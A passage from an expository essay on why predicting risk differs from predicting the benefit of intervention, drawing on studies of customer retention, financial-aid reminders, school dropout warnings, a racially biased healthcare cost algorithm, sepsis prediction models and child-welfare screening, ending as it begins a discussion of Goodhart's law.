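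*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested an alternative, choosing customers by their predicted response to the offer. The company makes the offer to a random sample of customers and compares them with others who didn't get it. It then trains a model on the results to estimate which kinds of customer respond, and uses that model to choose among everyone else. The data came from two field experiments. In one, a membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal message. In the other, a mobile-phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of bonus credit for topping up.

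Choosing customers by their estimated response led to churn rates 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points lower than choosing them by risk, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave increased churn. Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”* that these comparisons are simulations based on the experiments' data, so neither company ran two live campaigns side by side. Such simulations can be quite reliable because the companies had made their offers at random. Ascarza concludes only that the customers at highest risk are "not necessarily the best targets".

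### Reminders about financial aid

College students in the United States have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the nonprofit ideas42 sent texts and emails reminding randomly chosen students to do so before a deadline in June. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) uses the results from more than 53,000 students to compare ways of deciding whom to remind.

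The reminders worked well on average, raising the share of students who filed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. The comparison of targeting rules uses the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges could have reminded only half the students.

Athey and colleagues could estimate this without running each rule, because a lottery had decided who got reminders. For any rule, about half of the students it would remind had received reminders, and about half of the others had not. Doubling the number who filed among these students, whose treatment matched the rule, gives an estimate of how many of all the students would have filed under it. (In general, each student who filed counts as 1/p students, where p is the chance of the treatment they got.) To keep the test fair, the researchers ranked each student with a model trained on other students' data.

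| Whom the colleges remind | Students who file on time | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | none |
| The half least likely to file | about 38.5% | less than a third |
| A random half | about 40% | half |
| The half with the largest effects, by causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, by a simple model built on the chance of filing | about 41.7% | about 75% |

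Reminding the students least likely to file did clearly worse than choosing students by lottery, though they seem the natural choice because they have the most to gain. The researchers found no sign that the reminders discouraged any students, so the loss came from reminding students who mostly ignored them. Some of those students had already dropped out of college, and the effect was much smaller for them.

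A causal forest is a machine-learning method for estimating treatment effects. It builds thousands of decision trees, each of which splits students into small groups so that the estimated effect of a reminder differs as much as possible between groups. To estimate the effect for a new student, it finds the past students who most often land in that student's group and compares those who got reminders with those who didn't.

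The simple model did slightly better. It assumes that a reminder raises every student's log-odds of filing by the same amount, where log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)) and p is the chance of filing. An increase of 0.5 moves a student from 50% to about 62%, but one at 5% only to 8% and one at 95% only to 97%. Under this assumption, students who were already close to filing respond most. A text message is mild encouragement, so it makes sense that it worked best on students who needed only a little.

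This would have been hard to guess in advance. Reminding the students *most* likely to file did quite well, even though it sounds pointless, and it beat the causal forest when the colleges could remind a large share of students. Athey and colleagues learned which rule was good only because they had an experiment to test it on. In practice, texts are so cheap that a college could remind everyone, and filing on time is only an early stand-in for staying in college. The comparison matters more for help that costs more, such as an hour with an adviser.

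### Early warnings in schools and universities

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8, such as test scores and family income, to predict who will finish high school on time. School counsellors use the scores to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines almost a decade of the system's results. The predictions were accurate. About 97% of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk.

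It is much less clear whether the system helped anyone graduate. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the line between risk categories. These pupils are nearly identical apart from the label, so a difference in graduation between them is probably due to how schools responded to the label. Being in the higher-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the system may have done a lot of good or none. The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils far from the line, including those at the highest risk.

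Schools may have lacked the money or guidance to do much for the pupils on their lists. An earlier trial that Perdomo and colleagues describe randomly assigned 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early warning system or carry on without one. After a year, the schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence, but no improvement on the other measures, such as suspensions and low grades.

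Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether Wisconsin needs individual scores. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and information about schools and districts predicts dropping out almost as well as information about individual pupils. They argue that directing help to whole schools would raise graduation by at least as much as targeting individual pupils, at lower cost. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, and the experience with financial-aid reminders is a reason to test that assumption.

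Georgia State University had a much better result with a programme that gave students a dedicated adviser, a degree plan and warnings when they went off track. A predictive system produced some of the warnings. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports a randomised trial of the programme at 11 universities. After six years, the graduation rate at Georgia State was 7 percentage points higher among students in the programme than among those with the usual advising. Liu and colleagues cite this as a case where a data-driven system improved an outcome that matters.

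Across all 11 universities, however, the programme had no effect. Among roughly 10,000 students, 70% graduated whether or not they were in it. The trial's two main outcomes were whether students had graduated and whether they had either graduated or stayed enrolled. Ithaka S+R counted a result as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. Testing two outcomes at 11 universities makes 22 tests, so about two would be significant by chance even if the programme did nothing anywhere. Ithaka S+R highlights three, which are both outcomes at Georgia State and a *negative* result for enrolment at the University of California, Riverside.

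Georgia State probably wasn't just lucky, though. It had developed the programme and was the only university to run it for all six years. The others stopped after three, and several had trouble delivering all of it. Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial* judges the trial itself to be sound, although Arnold Ventures helped to pay for it.

Even if the 7 points are real, the prediction may have contributed little to them. Most of the programme's advisers started with 150 students or fewer, far below the usual load. They also found students to help through ordinary meetings as well as the algorithm's warnings, as *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) notes. The trial had no third group of students with the same advisers but no predictive warnings, so it can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the advising. It is therefore weak evidence for risk scores,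 though it is good evidence for several years of intensive advising at one university.

Other public programmes show how much the link between risk and benefit can vary. Liu and colleagues discuss a study of a US scheme that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to need benefits, and required those with high scores to attend training and job-search services. The scheme's model predicted better than earlier ones in other states, but its predictions were mostly unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, Illinois, courts used risk scores to recommend supervised release, in which defendants go home before trial under conditions such as electronic monitoring. Supervision seemed to prevent somewhat more missed court dates among higher-risk defendants, so ranking by risk partly worked. But the estimated benefit also differed by race, and supervision could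 affect two defendants with the same score quite differently.

### When a forecast is enough

Some decisions need only a forecast. Liu and colleagues borrow the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella doesn't affect the weather, and everyone knows what it does, so the person only needs to know the chance of rain. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs more than a forecast, because the doctor doesn't know how the drug will affect this patient.

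Sometimes we can decide whom to help by predicting who is at risk. Researchers in Los Angeles County predict who is about to become homeless so that outreach workers can offer them money. If the money is enough to keep almost anyone in their home, it helps the people at highest risk most, and predicting risk is the right task. But we can't learn from the prediction whether the money is enough.

A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse choice even when the choice doesn't affect what is being forecast. Suppose a delivery company is choosing between two routes, A and B, and its van is too small a part of the traffic to affect either.

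| | Route A | Route B | Average error | Choice | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 11 | | | |
| Forecast 1 | 14 | 15 | 4.0 | A | 10 |
| Forecast 2 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 0.7 | B | 11 |

Forecast 2 is far more accurate, but it puts the routes in the wrong order, and the company would send the van by the more expensive one. Forecast 1 is wrong by the same amount on both routes, so its errors cancel out when the company compares the routes. Ordinary training would score forecast 2 higher because it rewards a model for being close to the true costs.

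Decision-focused learning trains a model on the cost of the choices that its forecasts lead to. (Liu and colleagues call it decision-aware learning.) For each past day, the model forecasts the cost of every route, a route-finding program picks the route with the lowest forecast, and the loss is what that route really cost that day. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. In symbols, it looks for the forecasting function f that minimises

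E[ℓ(D\*(f(X)), Y)],

where D\* is the best decision if the forecast is right, Y is what actually happened, and ℓ is the cost of making that decision when Y happens. By this standard forecast 1 has a loss of 10 and forecast 2 a loss of 11.

This kind of training is difficult because small changes in a forecast usually don't affect the choice. If forecast 2's figure for route A improved from 11.2 to 11.0, the van would still take route B and the loss would still be 11. Training in small steps uses changes in the loss to find which direction is better, and here the loss doesn't change. Developers therefore usually train on a smoother formula that approximates the loss from the decision.

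A model trained this way may also be good for only one decision. Suppose a toll road opens at a known cost of 12. Forecast 1 puts the other routes at 14 and 15, so the company takes the toll road and pays 12. With forecast 2 it still takes route B and pays 11, so the more accurate forecast is now better. Forecast 1 would also be useless for telling a customer when the van will arrive. A perfectly accurate forecast would serve all these purposes equally well, and decision-focused learning would then have no advantage.

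Decision-focused learning also requires data that show how each possible choice would have turned out. Traffic sensors can record both routes on the same day, but the phone company never sees how a customer who got a call would have behaved without one. Changing the loss function can't supply that information, so the company needs to run an experiment or make strong assumptions about how it made past decisions.

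### Reasons to choose by risk anyway

Treatment effects are much harder to estimate than risks. In the invented example, 60% of high-risk customers leave without the offer and 58% leave with it. By observing 1,000 of these customers without making the offer, the company could estimate the 60% to within about 3 percentage points. If it ran an experiment that made the offer to half of the 1,000, it could estimate the effect only to within about 6 points, and the true effect is just 2. To narrow this to 2 points, it would need nearly 10,000 high-risk customers. It would also need a separate sample for every other kind of customer whose response it wanted to know.

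Without an experiment, estimating the effect of help depends on knowing why some people got it and others didn't. Nurses may have called the hospital's team to patients who looked grey and frightened, but the database doesn't record how patients looked. Those patients would do worse than others with the same blood pressure, and a model would wrongly count the difference as an effect of the visit. Estimated effects are also hard to check. Researchers can compare a risk model's predictions with what happened to each patient, but they can check an effect only as an average over groups.

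For these reasons, a good estimate of risk can sometimes be a better guide to action than a poor estimate of the action's effect. This is most likely when there is other evidence that the action works best for people at high risk. But a team that uses risk for this reason is assuming that high-risk people will benefit most, and the financial-aid reminders and the phone calls show that a plausible assumption about effects can be wrong.

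Need may also matter morally in its own right. Many people think that a city with too few homes should house the worst-off first, even if someone else would benefit a little more. Liu and colleagues accept this as a legitimate reason to choose by baseline risk, but they want organisations to state and defend it openly. If the stated aim is to put the worst-off first, predicting baseline risk is close to the right task, provided the model's label measures need. Future medical costs, which some health-care systems predict, are a poor measure. The argument is harder to apply to supervised release, which can burden the person who gets it. Liu and colleagues say that giving higher-risk defendants more scrutiny needs its own moral justification, and that efficiency is not enough.

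How far need should outweigh benefit is a hard question. Suppose the customers in the invented example were patients, and leaving meant dying. Treating the high-risk group would prevent 20 deaths, and treating the medium-risk group would prevent 120. Choosing the high-risk group would mean valuing each death prevented there at least six times as much as one prevented in the medium-risk group. If the numbers were 20 and 25 instead, many people would reasonably give priority to the sicker patients. A hospital can't tell from a risk score alone which of these situations it is in.

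### Combining the two

The simple model that did best with the financial-aid reminders is a hybrid. It first predicts each student's chance of filing without a reminder, which is easy to estimate because every student who got no reminder is an example. It then uses the experiment to estimate only how strongly a reminder influences students, which takes far less data than a separate estimate for every kind of student. It combines the two to rank students by how much a reminder would change their chance of filing.

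This works only if the assumed relationship between risk and effect is roughly right. Athey and colleagues also tried a more flexible hybrid, which learns from the data how much weight to give the causal forest's estimates. In simulations where the effects varied only a little beyond what the chance of filing explained, the simple model did well and the flexible hybrid came close. When the effects varied a lot beyond that, the causal forest did best and the flexible hybrid matched it. Halving the number of students favoured the simple model. A team that doesn't know which situation it is in would do well to start with the flexible hybrid.

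Companies that run many experiments can also combine them. *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) analyses many randomised marketing campaigns together and separates the differences in their effects into those due to the customer, the campaign's design and its timing. A customer's response to earlier offers can then help predict their response to the next one better than any single experiment could.

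A hospital could start more simply by forecasting each patient's outcome twice, once with a visit and once without, and showing the team both numbers. The team could then see who is in most danger and whom a visit could help, and decide how to weigh the two. But the forecasts would only matter if the team trusted them enough to use them. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial of software that recommended, for each unemployed person, the support programme with the best estimated effect. Critics of risk scores ask for software that does this task, but the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

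## Training on a convenient record in place of the thing wanted

The hospital's label is a transfer to intensive care. A transfer happens only when a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse, asks for a bed and gets one, so the label depends on what the doctors did as well as on how ill the patient was. Forecasting each patient's outcome with and without a visit would not solve this problem, because the outcome being forecast would still be a transfer.

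A label can go wrong in two main ways. It may measure something different from what people want to know, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient is. Or it may record what staff had already noticed or done, in which case the model learns to predict what staff notice and do.

### Ranking patients by what they will cost

Many health systems in the United States run care programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and the attention of a team of nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose who should join. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products with records from a large academic hospital, covering 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients.

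The software was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. It based this prediction on the previous year's insurance claims, which list a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked family doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

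The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call a score calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group, and this score came close for cost.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

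The score could be fair on cost but unfair on illness because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers found in earlier research, such as poor transport, inflexible jobs, lower trust in the health system and doctors' biases.

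A simplified calculation with invented prices shows how this produces the gap. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $10,000 of care for a White patient and $8,000 for a Black patient. A White patient with 3.8 conditions will then cost $38,000, the same as a Black patient with 4.75 conditions (38,000/8,000). A model that predicts cost perfectly gives these two patients the same score, so more accurate cost predictions can't close the gap.

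To measure the effect on who got help, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. These swaps raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

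### Three labels for the same patients

There were good reasons to predict cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the patients who will cost most might well gain most from better-organised care. Sicker patients cost more on average. Insurance claims record costs precisely, but there is no single precise measure of health. Most of the industry had also made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used products, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

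But these care programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. This suggests at least two other labels: "avoidable" cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flare up during the year.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model on each of these labels and one on total cost, using the same inputs and method. They then used records kept out of training to look at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

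| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, so a developer could defend choosing any of them. But the Black share of the top group is nearly twice as high under the illness model as under the cost model. Compared with the cost model's top group, the illness model's top group accounts for about a quarter less of total spending, about 40% more of the illness, and almost the same share of avoidable costs, the costs the programme is most likely to reduce.

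The illness label has faults too. A condition usually gets into the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who see doctors less often probably have more unrecorded illness. If so, this label also understates how ill Black patients are, though probably by less than cost does. It also measures need rather than benefit, so a hospital that uses it still assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

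When the researchers contacted the software's manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of cost and health, and kept the inputs and training method the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. When the paper came out, they were working on a better version for release. This is encouraging because changing a label is much easier than changing how a country provides health care. But someone first had to compare the scores with a measure of illness, and a developer who tested only the cost predictions would have had no reason to make that comparison.

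### Construct validity

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides building such a model into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose something in the records to represent what they want to know. For example, they might use cost to represent health need. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict what they chose. Held-back records can test only the prediction step, so the measurement step needs other evidence.

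Psychologists and political scientists have long had this problem with constructs such as intelligence and democracy. Jacobs and Wallach brought methods from those fields into the study of fairness in machine learning, and argue that fairness is also a construct that statistical measures capture imperfectly. Two of the main ideas are reliability, which means that a measure gives consistent results, and construct validity, which means that it captures what it is supposed to measure. Bathroom scales that always read three kilograms too heavy are reliable but not a valid measure of weight.

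Medical cost is probably as reliable as any label a hospital has. It also has some *predictive validity*, meaning that it correlates with other outcomes that should go with the construct. For example, sicker patients cost more. It does badly on *discriminant validity*, which requires a measure not to track something conceptually different, because cost tracks how easily people can get care as well as how much they need. A measure can correlate well with illness on average across all patients and still be badly wrong for one group of them.

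### A sepsis score that followed the doctors

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis. The early signs are vague, and doctors are often sure only afterwards. The "sepsis" label used to train a model is therefore the developers' inference from patient records about who had sepsis and when it began.

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use patient-records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

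This label records when clinicians recognised sepsis. If they missed a case entirely and nobody billed for it, the patient is labelled 0. The model could also use antibiotics as an input. An order for antibiotics is a strong sign that a doctor already suspects an infection, so the doctor doesn't need an alert based on that order.

Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, where 0.5 is guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an alert could have mattered most. The two groups had defined sepsis and its onset differently.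 Karandeep Singh, who worked on the evaluation, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the model did before clinicians had acted. The study used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to a chosen moment. The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for infection in the blood) or a test for lactate (a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis).

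| Scores counted | Accuracy | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria. Many scores from "before sepsis" were therefore for patients doctors were already testing or treating. Without those scores, the model did no better than chance. Blood cultures made the most difference of the four. When Kamran and colleagues counted all scores from before the blood culture order, regardless of other orders, the accuracy was 0.53.

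Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. It probably does not explain the whole fall, since any model has less data to work with early in a stay. Patients with sepsis typically had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments and patients' histories but not doctors' orders. Its accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So perhaps more than half of the fall in Epic's accuracy came from having to predict earlier, and the rest from losing the clues in doctors' orders. Either way, Epic's model did little at this hospital to identify patients before clinicians suspected sepsis.

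Even a perfect prediction of the formal onset of sepsis might not be enough, because doctors may want to treat patients well before then. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the international definition that many models use as a label (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that warned doctors four hours before Sepsis-3 onset would look early in a test, but its warning would come three hours after these clinicians, on average, wanted to start treatment. Eight written cases are a small sample, and clinicians reading a case at leisure may suspect sepsis sooner than they would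 on a busy ward.

### Newer sepsis models

Epic released a second version in 2022, and it is much better. Each hospital can train it on its own records, and its label is the Sepsis-3 clinical definition instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians' first relevant order. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, though more than 100 health-care organisations still had the old one.

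False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

Staff at these hospitals could see the alerts during the study, which makes the results harder to interpret. Sepsis-3 requires signs of organ failure together with a suspected infection, and researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order these, the order can cause the patient to be classified as having sepsis, and the alert is then counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after hospitals switched models, so this effect was probably small. But all four hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model, so the comparison doesn't show what the rates would have been without alerts.

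Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the new version without showing clinicians its scores. It scored patients on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts and elsewhere. Its accuracy under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.89. This did not fall when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. That is still far better than the first version's accuracy at Michigan, although the comparison is rough because the patients and definitions differed.

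Dutta and colleagues also applied two other standard definitions to the same visits, one used to judge the quality of US hospitals and the other for public-health statistics. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases, the public-health definition 3,881 and the quality definition 2,366. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. Cohen, Foster and colleagues found in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions* that even small differences in how researchers interpret Sepsis-3 affect the results. A hospital checking a sepsis model's accuracy should also ask how its developers decided who had sepsis.

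These accuracy figures don't show whether patients did better, but some studies have measured that directly, and their results are more encouraging than the history of Epic's first model might suggest. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied a model called COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. COMPOSER sends its alerts to nurses and gives no prediction when a patient's data are too unlike its training data. In the five months after its introduction, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends predicted 11.4%, so Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when nurses responded to an alert by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

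This was a before-and-after study, and the fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The death rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that the rate would otherwise have risen. The number of patients counted as having sepsis also rose, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. Multiplying these by the death rates gives roughly 22 or 23 sepsis deaths a month in both periods. If the alerts led staff to find and treat milder cases, the death rate would fall even if no lives were saved. But patients were about equally ill at onset in both periods, which counts against this explanation. The rise in cases may instead reflect more infections, since the alerts ran from December to April.

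*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews two randomised trials, which give firmer evidence about the speed of treatment. In one, with 598 emergency patients, a sepsis flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). In the other, at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

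The flag in the first of these trials came from Epic's original model. A score that mostly reflects what doctors already suspect may still be useful if it gets a pharmacist to prepare a drug sooner. The trial tested the flag and the message together, so it can't show how much either contributed, and one small trial is not enough to overturn the poor results elsewhere. But it is a reason to be careful about concluding that a system is useless because its label is flawed. Evidence on patients' outcomes is scarce for sepsis models generally. Of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured the effects of using an alert in real care.

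### Why people whom past help protected look safe

Sepsis labels also show decision dependency, because treatment affects them. If a doctor treats an infection so early that the patient's organs never start to fail, the patient does not meet the Sepsis-3 criteria and is labelled 0, like the patients the rapid-response team rescued.

Child-welfare screening is a clearer example. When somebody reports a worry about a child, a call screener decides whether the agency should investigate. Guerdan and colleagues describe a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced for these decisions. Its developers wanted to estimate the risk to a child before the county intervened.

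In this example, which uses invented figures, an agency has records of two types of family. Y is 1 if the child later comes to harm. T is 1 if the agency investigated and helped in the past, and 0 if it did not.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm without help | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of harm with help | 10% | 10% |
| Share that got help in the past | 90% | 10% |
| Harm in the pooled records | 15% | 19% |

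An ordinary model learns the rates in the last row, which are 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15% for type A and 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19% for type B. It therefore rates type A as safer, although children in type A families are three times as likely to come to harm if nobody helps. If the agency started closing type A cases because of their low scores, the rate of harm among these children would rise from 15% towards 60%.

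The general formula follows from the same arithmetic. Let π be the share of people with records X who got help. Then

E[Y | X] = (1 − π) × E[Y | X, T = 0] + π × E[Y | X, T = 1].

If the people who got help were otherwise no different from those with the same records who didn't, this becomes

E[Y | X] = E[Y(0) | X] + π × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X].

The first term on the right is the baseline risk, which the agency wants. The second is the treatment effect multiplied by how often people got help. Effective help lowers the risk, so this term is negative and the pooled records understate the baseline risk, most of all for people who often got help and benefited greatly from it. For type A, the formula gives 60% − 0.9 × 50% = 15%. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because data on a million families would only make the 15% estimate more precise.

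Guerdan and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Coston and others, models trained on pooled records systematically underestimated risk for high-risk people who would have responded best to help.

### Learning from the cases where nobody stepped in

The simplest correction is to train the model only on people who got no help, so that it estimates E[Y | X, T = 0]. For type A, these are the 10% of families the agency did not investigate. Their rate of harm is 60%, which is the right answer.

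The reasoning has two steps:

E[Y | X, T = 0] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y(0) | X].

The first step assumes that "no help" means the same thing in the data as in the question. This assumption, which statisticians call consistency, would fail if, for example, a charity that has since closed had helped the families the agency didn't. It also requires that helping one family does not change what happens to another.

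The second step assumes that, among families with the same records, the agency's decision had nothing to do with how much danger the child was in. This assumption, often called "no unmeasured confounding", is the hardest to defend. A call screener hears things that never reach the database, such as a caller's fear or a child crying in the background. If the screener judges well, the families who got no help were safer than their records suggest.

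For example, suppose the 10% of type A families whom the agency left alone had only a 30% chance of harm, and the other 90% would have had a chance of about 63% without help. The average risk without help is still 60%, but the corrected model would estimate 30%. That is closer than the 12% the pooled records would give, but it is only half the true risk.

Finally, there must be some families of every type who got no help, a condition called positivity or overlap. If the law requires the agency to investigate every report of an injured baby, no record can show what happens to injured babies when nobody investigates. A model will still produce a number for these babies, but it will extrapolate from other kinds of case. Even when such families exist, there may be few of them. The agency can learn from only about 100 out of 1,000 type A families.

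Developers can do something about the hidden reasons if they have information about past cases that won't be available when the model is in use. Call the extra information Z. It might be notes on what a caller said, which somebody typed up before the screener's decision but too slowly for a model to use during a call. The developers first estimate the risk without help using both X and Z, and then average over the values of Z found among families with the same X:

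E[Y(0) | X] = E[ E[Y | X, Z, T = 0] | X ].

This formula only requires the decision to be unrelated to the danger among families with the same records *and* the same notes. That assumption is easier to believe, but some of the bias will remain if the notes leave out the child crying in the background.

A lender has the opposite problem. It wants to know whether people would repay a loan, so it needs E[Y(1) | X], where T = 1 means getting the loan. But it can learn only from people it has already lent to, and if loan officers judged character well, those borrowers were better risks than other people with the same records.

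The correction also needs an outcome that the agency can observe whether or not it stepped in. Placement in foster care does not qualify, because the agency observes it only for families it has investigated. A model trained on the other families would have no placements to learn from and would rate every child as safe. A second report about the same child is a better choice here because it can come in either way. But it depends on a teacher or neighbour noticing something and deciding to call, and some families have many more people watching them than others. An agency that switches to this label to fix its decision dependency may run into the same problem as with medical costs, where a convenient record measures something different for different groups.

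For sepsis, the correction fails completely if T means getting antibiotics and the label is the usual version of Sepsis-3. This label requires antibiotics, so every untreated patient is labelled 0, and E[Y | X, T = 0] is zero for every patient. A hospital would need an outcome that doesn't depend on a doctor's suspicion, such as death or organ failure that shows up in routine tests. These outcomes have many causes besides sepsis, so the model's predictions would be less specific to sepsis. The model would also have few untreated patients to learn from, since doctors treat nearly everyone with clear signs of a serious infection.

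The hospital with the rapid-response team can easily improve its labels by counting deaths on the ward as well as transfers to intensive care, so that a patient who dies before anyone arranges a bed is no longer labelled 0. Patients whom the team rescued will still have the wrong label. To correct for those, the hospital would have to record whom the team visited and, as far as it can, why.

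## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect measure

Counting deaths as well as transfers would improve the hospital's measure, but it would still have faults. How much they matter depends on how the hospital uses the measure. A measure that is roughly right about ordinary patients and routines is good enough to describe last month's wards. But if the hospital searches for the option with the highest score, the measure has to be right about that option, which may have scored highest because the measure is wrong about it.

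### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces Goodhart's law to this observation. A better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

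Several different things can cause the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted them into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

- *Regressional.* The measure contains error, so choosing a high score also tends to choose a high error. A basketball team that picked players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency*, would miss many of the best ones.
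- *Extremal.* The measure and the need go together in the usual range but not at the extremes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
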